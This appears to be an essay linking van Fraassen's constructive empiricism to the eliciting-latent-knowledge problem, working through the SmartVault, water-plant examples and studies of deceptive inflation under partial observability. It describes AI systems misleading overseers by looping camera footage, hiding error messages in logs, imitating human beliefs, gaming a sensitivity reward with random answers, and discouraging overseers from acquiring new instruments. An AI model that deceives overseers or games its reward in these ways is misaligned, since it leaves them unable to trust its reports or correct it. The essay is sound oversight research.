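An empiricist might say that science becomes a different enterprise when its standard changes, so success before and after can't be compared. Dellsén compares this to changing the rules of chess so that stalemate counts as a win. A player who knows the change is coming will prepare for the rules in force at her next tournament, whether or not anyone still calls the game chess. The empiricist could instead add extending observation as a second aim of science. Van Fraassen replies similarly that science may also aim at theories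 with greater scope, and that scientists may want better powers of observation for that purpose. Dellsén objects that a realist can explain why science would have the extra aim, since better observation helps people find the truth, while an empiricist can only add the aim without explaining it.

Alessio Gava (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm: No Threat to Constructive Empiricism*, thinks Dellsén has overlooked that nobody ever knows that a theory is empirically adequate, so nobody is in a position to protect one that is. Scientists keep testing theories they believe to be true for much the same reason. Gava also points out that the image a microscope produces is itself observable. If a theory of how hornets fly conflicts with the image a researcher sees when examining a wing, the theory was already empirically inadequate, and using the microscope only revealed it.

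This is a good defence of human scientists, but it is less reassuring about an AI trained by reward. Gava's argument is about what it makes sense for people to do when they don't know whether their theory is adequate. Training doesn't depend on the AI knowing whether its theory is adequate. Advice to keep new instruments out of the plant could raise the reward, just as advice to leave the wall up could.

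How the reward combines the answers matters. Suppose the overseers can check 100 of the reporter's claims, and 95 are right. A new microscope lets them check 20 more, and 12 of those are right.

| How the overseers score the reporter | Before the microscope | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checked claims that are right | 95% | 89% |
| Number of checked claims that are right | 95 | 107 |

A reporter scored on the share of its answers that are right does worse after the purchase, while one scored on the number of right answers does better. Empirical adequacy is stricter than either score, because a single error about something observable violates it. A new instrument can therefore make a set of existing answers go from adequate to inadequate, but never the reverse. Counting right answers resembles van Fraassen's extra aim of greater scope. It removes the incentive not to buy the instrument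 in this example, but it would also reward a reporter for padding its reports with easy claims.

The incentive can affect training only if the reporter's answers influence which instruments the overseers acquire, for instance because the overseers ask the reporter whether the plant needs a microscope. Adopting the realist's target wouldn't remove this incentive as long as developers still computed the reward from records.

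### Four cases for an AI's reports

Van Fraassen also denies that admitting new members to the community puts an adequate theory at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, from *Reply to the Conference Participants* (2024), in four cases. In each, the new members report observing something the old members can't. The cases differ in whether the old members can duplicate the reports with instruments and whether the reports fit the theory the community accepts.

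Suppose the new member is an AI, and the overseers accept a theory on which the plant's treatment leaves nothing harmful in the water.

| | The report fits the accepted theory | The report conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruments can duplicate it** | The AI reports harmless microbes in the tank, and a microscope shows them | The AI reports live parasites in the treated water, and a microscope shows them |
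| **Instruments cannot duplicate it** | The AI reports that the water contains nothing harmful, even of kinds that no test detects | The AI reports a harmful organism that survives treatment and that no test detects |

The reports in the left-hand column agree with the theory, so they don't change it. The parasites seen under the microscope refute it, but van Fraassen says this isn't a result of admitting the AI as a member, since the old members could have refuted the theory themselves with the microscope.

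In the remaining case, where no test detects the organism, van Fraassen says that the old members can reasonably withhold belief about whether the newcomer's report is a genuine observation. They can then keep regarding their theory as adequate to everything they count as observed.

This protects the theory, but it seems to take back part of the AI's admission as a member. If the AI's surprising reports count as observations only when an instrument can duplicate them, the overseers are treating it as an unverified indicator rather than a full member. This condition also fits poorly with van Fraassen's earlier idea of a marriage of opinions, in which the partners' shared opinion had to become vague enough to cover both of their views.

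The undetectable organism is also the case where the overseers might need the AI most. If a microscope can show what the AI reported, they could have found it without the AI, though perhaps later. If a report agrees with what they already believe, it gives them little reason to act differently. From a true report of a harmful organism that no test detects, they would learn something they didn't believe and couldn't have found out themselves. But they can't distinguish such a report from a false alarm by looking.

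Withholding belief from every such report would also affect warnings and reassurances unequally. Suppose the AI says that the water is free of organisms no test can detect. The overseers can't check this either, but they may accept it because it agrees with their theory. They would then accept a false reassurance more readily than a true warning, although their evidence is equally poor for both.

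If microscopes have confirmed 90 of the AI's last 100 surprising reports, the overseers have some reason to take the next one seriously. But that record covers only reports that instruments could check, and an AI may be less accurate, or less honest, about things that nobody can check. The overseers could also check what the AI predicts will happen if the organism is there, such as illness in particular streets next week, though they would learn the result only after people had drunk the water.

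They could also try to build a test for the organism. A working test would let them check the AI's report by trying to duplicate it. They might well ask the AI to help design the test, and the incentive that Dellsén's argument suggests could then do harm. If the AI is rewarded for its share of right answers about what people can currently observe, and its warning was true but unscored before the test, it gains from the test only if the reward counts the new success. It also stands to lose if its other answers about undetected organisms were wrong.

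## How a reporter can match the overseers' view and still mislead them

An organism that no test detects is an extreme case, but overseers can be mistaken in much the same way about something as easy to see as a diamond on a pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a great many sensors and actuators (doors, traps and other devices that act on the room). The controls are too complicated for people, so developers build an AI to operate them. It has three parts:

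- The predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
- The planner searches many action sequences for one whose forecast footage people would rate highly. To speed this up, the developers train a model to imitate people's ratings.
- The reporter is a second output of the predictor's network, so it can draw on everything the predictor computes on the way to a forecast.

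People give high ratings to footage that shows the diamond in place, so a plan can earn high ratings by tampering with the camera instead of stopping thieves. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The planner can choose a plan like that without intending to deceive, because it searches for plans that produce good-looking footage.

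More cameras would defeat the simpler tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might get past them all, and because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They would rather ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

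If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, something in its computation must reflect the taped photo. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram in which nodes represent variables, arrows show which variables depend on which, and probabilities specify how. Real networks are messier, but a training method that fails even in this simple case isn't reliable.

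The predictor fixes the nodes for the plan and the footage so far, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads off its forecast of the remaining footage. The nodes in between describe what happens in the room, including whether a photo is covering the lens.

People have a Bayes net of their own, with nodes such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the camera works". Suppose an overseer who has seen the plan, but not the end of the video, gives these probabilities:

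- 0.72 that the diamond stays.
- 0.20 that a thief takes it and the camera works.
- 0.08 that a thief takes it and fakes the footage.

The video ends with the diamond in view. After a theft, a working camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the overseer can rule out a theft with a working camera, which had probability 0.20. That leaves 0.72 for the diamond being there and 0.08 for it being gone, so her probability that it is there becomes 0.72/0.80 = 0.9.

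A direct translator is a reporter that starts from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for each position in the room, whose value represents what is there. The direct translator looks up the positions just above the pedestal, finds only air, sets the human node "the diamond is on the pedestal" to false, and answers "no".

A human simulator takes only the plan and the footage from the predictor. It then repeats the overseer's calculation, gets 0.9, and answers "yes".

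The developers train the reporter on cases that people can fully understand. They let a weak AI run the vault, so any tampering is obvious, and they label each case with the right answer.

| What happens | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes up a photo and the tape shows | No | No | No |
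| A thief fakes the footage perfectly | Not in the training set | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. When every label is correct, both reporters match them all and have the same loss, so the labels don't favour either one. If people make mistakes in labelling, the human simulator has the lower loss. With three wrong labels in a thousand, it reproduces all three, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct answers.

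Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator anyway, since the predictor has already computed what happened. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, so the developers might also add a penalty for complexity to discourage it. But translation gets harder as the predictor's net grows. A reporter that has to find a diamond among nodes for individual atoms could be more complex than one that imitates a person watching a video, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

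These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

### Better labels

The obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case herself. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks weaknesses 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The direct translator gets this case right, unlike a reporter that imitates the observer.

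But a more thorough human simulator could check all one hundred weaknesses, as an ideally careful person would, and discover the operator's trick. It would then match her labels as well as the direct translator does. It would still fail if the vault's AI found an attack that no person could have thought of, such as one that corrupts a computer's memory through a transistor effect unknown to human physics.

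People could try to learn the missing physics with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and good at science. The operator could then stage attacks that use the new physics, and a reporter limited to people's old understanding would get those cases wrong.

Christiano and colleagues base this counterexample on the amount of computation that training takes. The predictor acquired its information by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which makes many small adjustments to a network's numbers to reduce its loss. Science improves people's understanding through steps that people can follow. There is no reason to expect the two processes to yield the same facts from the same amount of computation. For example, they compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts how proteins fold, with a model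 that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take far more computation to train.

The method is meant to need only a little more computation than training the AI without it. With so little extra computation, the assistants might not work out the physics behind the attack. In that case, a human simulator that used everything people had learned would match all the labels and still miss the attack.

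This objection is weaker than it may sound. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new training methods in 2022, says that people could probably understand the missing facts eventually, given enough time or AI assistance. They can't do so within the budget, so this problem matters less to an organisation willing to spend several times as much. A separate difficulty is that people and the predictor may divide the world into different concepts.

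### A reporter that picks a story at random

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, several of the contest's 197 proposals started from two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator's answers differ. The developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

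A bad reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to generate random-looking choices. With the overseer's probabilities, it might work like this:

1. It calculates, as the human simulator does, that the footage leaves a 0.9 chance that the diamond is there and a 0.1 chance of a theft with faked footage.
2. It takes the last digit of some unrelated number in the predictor's internal state.
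3. If the digit is 0, it picks a world in which a thief took the diamond. Otherwise it picks a world in which the diamond is safe.
4. It answers every question as if that world were the real one.

The reporter's answers vary with the internal state, and they never contradict the footage or one another. On the training cases, people are confident about what happened, so almost any world the reporter could pick gives the right answers. But the digit is unrelated to the diamond. The reporter describes a theft one time in ten whether or not there was one, so its answer gives no evidence about whether a theft happened.

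If the overseer's 0.9 is accurate, the reward for sensitivity has made the reports less accurate. A reporter that always answers "yes" to such footage is right 90 per cent of the time, while the randomising reporter is right 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

This reporter has a single model that fits the whole record, rather than drawing its answers from different models, but that model can still be wrong about the room.

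Rewarding a reporter for answers that help a person predict future footage doesn't solve the problem either, and can make it worse. Suppose the diamond is gone and the camera is showing looped footage of it. A person told that the diamond is there will correctly expect to keep seeing it on screen, while a person told only that it is gone will wrongly expect to see an empty pedestal. As the Alignment Research Center points out, the human simulator's answers are more useful for this kind of prediction because they are based on how people expect the world to work.

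### Why constructive empiricism is not to blame

In the SmartVault case, the human simulator's "yes" fails van Fraassen's standard as well as the realist's, because it is false about something observable. The diamond is missing, and anyone standing in the vault would see an empty pedestal. The case therefore doesn't count against constructive empiricism, even though the AI's answer matches what the overseers see and misleads them about what lies behind it.

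The reporter's answer fits the record, since the footage shows a diamond and nothing in it contradicts the answer. But an overseer who agreed entirely with van Fraassen's philosophy of science could still complain, without having to believe in anything unobservable, that the reporter had told her something false about the vault.

Waiting for more footage might not expose the mistake. The Alignment Research Center says a training method has to work even when the camera and actuators are no longer connected to the vault and a convincing simulation has replaced it. No later action would then reveal anything wrong, so the human simulator's answer about the pedestal could fit everything the overseers ever saw and still be false.

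A fake diamond is a harder case. If a thief replaces a diamond with a copy that looks perfect to the naked eye, the two stones may differ only in their chemistry, which van Fraassen counts as unobservable. But the swap itself was observable, because a person in the room would have seen the thief make it. A reporter that denies the swap therefore still fails, even if nobody witnessed it.

Choosing van Fraassen's target wouldn't make the reporter honest, because the people who label its training data can be wrong about the pedestal. The developers would have the same labels if they chose the realist's target.

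### Facts that only the realist's target covers

Some false reports meet van Fraassen's standard. The report that blamed a chemical for the illness at the water plant might be one of them. The same can happen with other pathogens and toxins, but only if the rival explanations match on everything people could see.

Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If a poisoner put something in their drinks, a reporter that is right about everything observable, as van Fraassen's standard requires, must mention it, because anyone at the bar could have seen her do it. If the cause was a virus that one guest brought, a reporter might instead blame a toxin that bacteria produced in the rice. That explanation is false, and it also fails van Fraassen's standard if the virus later spreads to the guests' families, who never ate the rice.

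The attack on the chip has an observable part and a hidden one. Suppose it corrupts the camera's memory so that the screen keeps showing a diamond after a theft. The reporter must still say that the pedestal is empty. But it could blame the corrupted memory on a stray particle from space, when the vault's AI had caused it by sending a pattern of electrical signals through the chip. If the overseers replace the chip whichever explanation they hear, no observable event may ever contradict the wrong one, but only from the right one would they learn that the AI can do this again.

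Christiano and colleagues draw the line in a different place from both van Fraassen and the realist. They want to rule out unusual explanations of why people on camera look safe. Actors might be playing those people, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, and people could discover either by looking. But they also want to rule out that computers too small to see unaided are controlling people's neurons.

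They don't ask for every hidden fact, though. If Bob picks the number 7 because tiny machines disturbed the electric field around a neuron, they would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people expect nothing more detailed. If a machine has replaced part of Bob's brain and produces the answer "Paris" when someone asks him for the capital of France, they would call it plainly false to say that he answered from what he learned in school. They care whether the ordinary explanation people have in mind is true. For the chip, they would accept a report that the diamond had gone for reasons beyond human understanding. Only the realist's target also requires the reporter to be right about the transistors if someone asks.

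### A theorem about people who see only part of what happens

The SmartVault is a thought experiment, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses part of the problem mathematically. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of things an AI has done, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the AI towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

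In this set-up, the AI sees the full state of its environment, while the person sees only observations, such as a log file. From these she assigns a probability to each possible course of events. She values what she sees at the average worth of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The bigger the difference in value between two options, the more likely she is to pick the better-looking one. Standard training assumes that she saw everything, so it teaches the AI to maximise how good things look to her.

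Let J be the true average value of the AI's way of acting, which researchers call its policy, and let J_obs be its average value as the person sees it. In some runs she overestimates the value and in others she underestimates it. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, both counted as zero in runs where they don't apply, then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

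- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a larger average overestimate and also looks better to the person.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a smaller average underestimate but is truly worse. The AI does real damage to its work in order to make a good impression.

One theorem compares a truly best policy that doesn't look best with one that only looks best. If each state of the environment always produces the same observation, the policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

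The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its overestimate is larger, which together with the higher J_obs makes this deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which together with the lower J makes this overjustification.

For example, suppose a safe diamond is worth 10 and a lost one 0, and the overseers trust the footage completely. The vault's AI can choose between two plans:

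| | Guard the diamond | Loop the footage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the camera shows it | 80% | 100% |
| True value, J | 8 | 5 |
| Value as the overseers see it, J_obs | 8 | 10 |
| Average overestimate, E⁺ | 0 | 5 |
| Average underestimate, E⁻ | 0 | 0 |

Looping the footage is a case of deceptive inflation. A general distrust of cameras wouldn't stop it. If the overseers gave a diamond on screen only a 0.6 chance of being real, looping would still look better, at 6 against 4.8 for the other plan.

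Distrust can help when it applies to a particular observation. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs software and can hide its error messages. If the log contains nothing about a package, the person reading it can't tell whether the AI skipped the package or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If she is too trusting, training teaches the AI to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If she is too suspicious of silence, the AI learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read, which is overjustification. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the AI switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

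The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't establish how large either failure will be, and overjustification can leave people better informed. It also depends on the person not knowing the AI's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, her average estimate would be correct even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI tells people what happened, so the theorem applies directly to the planner's choice of plan and only by analogy to the reporter's answers.

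Lang and colleagues also asked whether training could correct for the person's limited view if developers knew exactly what she believed after each observation. They found that it sometimes could. Developers could then infer her values from her choices in the example of the long logs, but not in the example of the hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI had switched off error messages. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, she would make the same choices whether both outcomes were worth 10 to her or one were worth 0 and the other 20. This is another case of underdetermination, since her choices fit more than one set of values. In four small tests, correcting for her beliefs produced the best policy three times, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

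Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, made the approach more realistic, though their work is also theoretical. They model the person as judging a few features of what happened, because nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events. They describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know these people thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping.

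This works fully only if overseers' beliefs vary enough. Suppose overseers care about the diamond and about the guard's safety. They rate footage 12 when they think both are safe, and 10 when they think the diamond is safe but the guard is hurt. Developers can infer that the diamond is worth 10 and the guard's safety 2. If the overseers always think either that both are safe or that neither is, developers learn only that the two together are worth 12.

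Even with complete information about values, developers would still have to find out whether the diamond was there. Lang and Forré assume that developers know which features each course of events really has. They suggest that large pretrained models might help supply that information, but developers would then need to know whether those models report it correctly.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, try to give the evaluators a better view. They train a second AI to review everything the first one did and point out deception, while a verifier checks its accusations and penalises the first AI for the ones it confirms. They prove that the first AI will behave honestly if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalties outweigh what the AI gains by deceiving, and they report improvements in tests on small language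 models. The method suits cases where the evidence is available but people don't have time to read it all, such as an error hidden in a long log. It offers less protection when the evidence lies in chip physics that neither the second AI nor the verifier understands.

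## When reports about observables are enough for a decision

The vault's overseers want to keep a diamond, and the water plant's overseers want to keep people well. Anyone in the right place could see whether they had succeeded. If a reporter is right about everything observable, its errors about transistors or parasites may not matter to the overseers.

One advantage of holding a reporter only to that standard is that someone could in principle check each of its claims by looking. Another is that the reporter commits itself to less. A reporter that is 95 per cent sure people will fall ill, and 60 per cent sure that parasites will be the cause if they do, should be only 57 per cent sure of both. Van Fraassen similarly argues that someone who risks believing that a theory is empirically adequate need not "hang for a sheep as for a lamb" by believing it true.

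False theories about unobservable things have also been useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats van Fraassen's list of theories that explained a great deal but that nobody now thinks true, including Newton's theory of gravitation, which explains the tides. A harbour master who needs to know how deep the water will be at noon can still rely on Newton's theory, even though gravity is not the force Newton took it to be.

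### When hidden states drop out

Let o stand for an observable outcome, U(o) for its value to the overseers, and P(o | do(a)) for the probability of o if they carry out action a. If they care only about observable outcomes, then:

Expected value of a = the sum over o of P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" distinguishes carrying out an action from learning that it happened. Plants mostly shut down when something is wrong, so learning that one has shut down is evidence that people nearby are ill, even though shutting down protects them.

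The formula contains no hidden states. The reporter may need to consider parasites to work out the probabilities, but once those probabilities reflect all its information, also telling the overseers about the parasites would not change which action comes out best.

This stops being true if the overseers also care about a hidden state z for its own sake. The value of an outcome is then U(o, z), and the sum has to run over both o and z. Suffering is the most important example. Suppose the plant keeps fish in a tank of incoming water to detect poisons, and kills and replaces them every month. Either of two available drugs leaves a fish motionless in seconds and dead within a minute, but one makes it unconscious first and the other may only paralyse it. The anaesthetic costs 3 and the paralytic costs 1. An overseer who cares only about what she can see will buy the paralytic. If she would pay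 10 to prevent a fish's suffering, and there is an even chance that a paralysed fish suffers, the paralytic's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and she should buy the anaesthetic.

It is debatable whether suffering is unobservable in van Fraassen's sense. He counts experiences as theoretical entities unless people already understand them as part of the observable phenomena they ordinarily recognise. The pain of a yelping, limping dog arguably passes that test. The pain of a paralysed fish, if it feels any, seems to fail, because a bystander would perceive no sign of it.

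### The boil notice

Suppose now that illness at the plant isn't certain. An outbreak would cost 100, and a shutdown, which would prevent it, costs 5. The reporter says that if the supply continues, people will fall ill with probability 0.08. Continuing then has an expected cost of 8, so the overseers should shut the plant down, as they should at any probability above 0.05. They can make this decision without the reporter mentioning a parasite.

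Then someone suggests telling the town to boil its water. A boil notice costs 1. If everyone follows it, it removes the danger from parasites but does nothing about a chemical toxin.

| Expected cost | If the cause is parasites | If the cause is a chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the supply | 8 | 8 |
| Shut down | 5 | 5 |
| Issue a boil notice | 1 | 9 |

The two causes carry the same risk of illness, so it did not matter which one was present when there were only two options. With the third option, the overseers should issue the notice if the cause is parasites and shut down if it is a chemical. If they give parasites a probability p, the notice has an expected cost of 9 − 8p, which is below the shutdown's cost of 5 whenever p is more than a half. At p = 0.6 it is 4.2. If they could find out the cause before choosing, their expected cost would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. Knowing the cause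 is therefore worth 1.6 to them, about a third of the cost of a shutdown.

The formula still holds. The reporter gave the probability of illness for two actions, and the overseers now need it for a third. If it had told them that a boil notice would bring the risk to zero, they could have made the right choice without hearing about the cause.

But a report about observables can cover only the options somebody has thought of. A claim about a hidden cause, such as "There are parasites in the water," also helps with options that come up later. Overseers who know something about parasites can work out that an ultraviolet lamp would probably help and that a carbon filter meant for chemicals might not, even if the report mentions neither.

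How many questions the name of a cause answers depends on how detailed the name is and on what the listeners know. Some parasites survive chlorination, so an overseer thinking of adding more chlorine would need to know which kind she has. If the reporter used a word for the cause that only it understood, she would learn nothing about any option. A wrong name can do harm. If the reporter says "parasites" when the cause is a chemical, the overseer will order a boil notice, with an expected cost of 9, instead of a shutdown costing 5. The reporter would do better to give its probability for each cause.

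### Options that nobody takes

An overseer can do without knowing the cause if she can ask the reporter about each new option and get right answers. The middle target, truth about observables, doesn't ensure right answers, because it covers only what actually happens, while the formula requires probabilities for every option. If the overseers shut the plant down, nobody drinks the water, and the reporter could meet van Fraassen's standard and still be wrong about whether people would have fallen ill or a boil notice would have failed.

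Evidence from other towns narrows the gap, because a theory that fits all actual phenomena has to fit the result of every boil notice that anyone ever issues. Suppose that in 100 towns with the same symptoms, boiling worked in 60. The reporter can then say that a notice has a 0.6 chance of working here, which gives the expected cost of 4.2. To lower that to 2.6, the overseers must know whether their town is like the 60 or like the 40. The two groups differ in the hidden cause, and the overseers can't tell them apart from records of observable events unless some visible sign accompanies that cause.

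The overseers could also make an option actual on a small scale by issuing the notice in a few randomly chosen districts and comparing how many people fall ill there and elsewhere. This would show whether boiling works, but people in the other districts would keep drinking the water in the meantime.

Van Fraassen denies that there are, in general, objective facts about what would have happened. He thinks a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were the case, is true or false only relative to what the speaker holds fixed. In one of his examples, a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. "If Tom were to light the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if the speaker holds fixed that the fuse and barrel are connected, but false if she holds fixed that Tom is terrified of explosions, because he would light the fuse only after disconnecting it.

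The same ambiguity can arise when the plant manager asks whether people will fall ill if she keeps the supply open. The reporter could hold fixed that she is careful and would keep it open only after replacing the filter, and so answer that nobody will. The "do" in the formula removes this ambiguity by holding fixed the state of the plant up to the moment of choice, including the cracked filter, and changing only what she does.

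Van Fraassen treats possibility in a similar way. Calling something possible means that it appears in some model of the theory one accepts, and calling it necessary means that it appears in every model. Monton and van Fraassen quote his earlier remark that such talk "describes features of our models, not features of the world". Suppose a parasite theory and a chemical theory both fit everything observable that ever happens, but a boil notice prevents the illness only in the parasite theory's models. Both theories meet van Fraassen's standard, so it doesn't help the manager choose which one to rely on when deciding whether to issue the notice.

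### Ladyman's objection

Counterfactuals also seem to lie inside the definition of the middle target. The crack behind the wall counts as observable because anyone who stood in front of it would see it, and nobody ever does. James Ladyman argued in *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000) that van Fraassen therefore needs the objective facts about possibility that he wants to avoid. Applied to the crack, the argument as Monton and van Fraassen reconstruct it goes roughly like this:

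1. "The crack is observable" is objectively true or false.
2. It implies that if someone were in front of the crack in good light, she would see it.
3. Whatever an objective truth implies is also objectively true.
4. So some counterfactuals are objectively true, which van Fraassen denies.

He can't avoid this problem by reading the "if" in the second step as the plain "if" of elementary logic. A plain conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so everything that nobody ever encounters would count as observable.

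Monton and van Fraassen reply that "implies" is ambiguous. People say that science implies that smoking threatens your health, but science contains no information about you. The speaker assumes that you are human and applies a general claim to your case. "The crack is observable" implies the counterfactual in this looser sense, given facts about people that the speaker holds fixed. When an implication depends on context in this way, the premise can be objectively true without the conclusion being so, and the third step therefore fails.

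They also argue that being observable is an ordinary factual property, despite the "-able". A neighbour of van Fraassen's did research for the Canadian armed forces on which gun flashes soldiers could see at night from within rifle range. The neighbour measured the duration and brightness of the flashes and related them to conditions such as humidity and background light. His results would apply even to a flash that nobody saw, and they wouldn't mention other possible worlds. In the same way, whether the moons of Jupiter are observable depends on what the moons are like and what human eyes are like.

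According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladyman argued in reply in 2004 that research on things people have observed can't establish what they would see in a case nobody ever observes, unless the regularities it finds are objective laws. A pattern that merely happens to hold among the flashes someone tested doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. In 2007, Paul Dicken suggested a different solution, in which a constructive empiricist accepts counterfactuals about observability without believing them, just as she accepts what a theory says about electrons. She can then rely on them in her work and stay agnostic about whether anything in the world makes them true.

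Dicken's proposal seems to fit van Fraassen's account of science well, but it is less helpful for setting a reporter's target. Overseers can act on a counterfactual they accept without believing. But if they accept that a boil notice would work, and it wouldn't, people fall ill. The overseers need the reporter to be right about what the notice would do.

Monton and van Fraassen point out that "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter" can be true even if nobody ever opens the drawer. The letter's being there, together with some generalisations about light and vision, is enough to make it true. Likewise, the boil notice would have prevented the illness because there were parasites in the water and boiling kills them. But parasites, unlike the letter, are unobservable. So whether people would have fallen ill, which is a question about something observable, depends on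 an unobservable fact that the middle target lets the reporter get wrong.

They add that constructive empiricism would survive even if Ladyman were right, because someone could believe in objective facts about possibilities and still be a constructive empiricist. She might believe what theories say about observable things, actual or merely possible, and remain agnostic about unobservable things of both kinds. A target built on this combination would serve overseers better than van Fraassen's own. It would resemble modal empirical adequacy, which Hricko credits to Ronald Giere and, more recently, Quentin Ruyant. A reporter that met it would be right about who would fall ill under a boil notice, a new filter or any other measure, and about what image a microscope would show if someone bought one. Overseers who cared only about observable outcomes, and who asked about the right options, could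 choose as well as if the reporter had named the parasites.

### Whether narrow questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues also hope to do without the whole truth. In an appendix to their 2021 report, they say they mainly want "narrow elicitation", which means getting correct answers to questions that already make sense to people, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. They are willing to let important things happen that people have no way of asking about.

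They think there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. They also wouldn't need answers in borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

For a modern plant manager, "Are there parasites in the water?" is a narrow question, so Christiano and colleagues would require more of a reporter here than van Fraassen's standard does. The question would not have been narrow for people who blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues consider overseers like that who have an AI whose own model contains viruses, and they wouldn't require the AI to explain viruses. Ideally, it would say that miasma was present when a real infection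 had gone round, since something real underlies the pattern that people call miasma.

If those overseers ran the water plant and the reporter told them that there was miasma about, they might air their houses and go on drinking the water. If they asked whether boiling the water would keep people well, the reporter could say yes, because the question is concrete and has a clear answer. But their theory gives them little reason to ask. The boil notice was useful to the modern overseers partly because they already had the concept of a parasite, and narrow elicitation doesn't give overseers concepts they lack.

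Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to choose among long-range plans without anyone having to judge the distant future with today's understanding. A person uses the reporter's answers to compare possible versions of herself a day from now and choose which one she would prefer to make later decisions. She might choose a version who has eaten over one who has missed a meal, for instance. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then picks the plan it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

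Small mistakes could add up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 0.999 chance of preserving someone's good judgement, and nobody ever recovered from a bad choice, her judgement would have only a 0.37 chance of surviving a thousand days. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process could go wrong, but reply that people already live with this risk, since what they do today shapes who they are tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, which people often notice and correct, but it is weaker if somebody is steering the choices.

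A brilliant marketer could choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote herself to making paperclips. She eats, sleeps and stays healthy each day, and no narrow question reveals anything wrong. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish a clever plan from random noise when the plan works for reasons she doesn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with the people she would have become if she had watched other advertisements. Before seeing any of them, she had no strong preference about which to watch, and nearly all those other versions of her would think a world of paperclips was a bad outcome, so the AI should discount the version who wants it. Christiano and colleagues notice that this could go wrong. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, then most possible versions of a person would be mad, and the comparison would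 favour what they want over what people who breathe ordinary air want. To avoid this, they would give extra weight to the conditions that humans are adapted to.

The comparison requires correct answers about advertisements that nobody watched. The case for narrow questions therefore depends on counterfactuals, including what a clever opponent might have done instead when there is one. Christiano and colleagues say that getting answers about an opponent's alternatives may well remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation. They have some hope, because any system that plans far ahead has to consider such alternatives at least implicitly. But a system could use them in planning without anyone being able to get honest answers about them.

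Leaving hard questions for later also assumes that they can wait. Christiano and colleagues mention that people may not yet have the concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. They would leave that question to wiser successors, and they assume that people are content for AI systems to do the basics in the meantime, according to current moral views. Waiting is reasonable for decisions that people can still make later, such as how to use undeveloped land. But the plant kills fish every month, and if the paralytic leaves them in pain, a better understanding of fish in fifty years won't help those killed before then.

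## Whether successful prediction is a reason to believe in hidden causes

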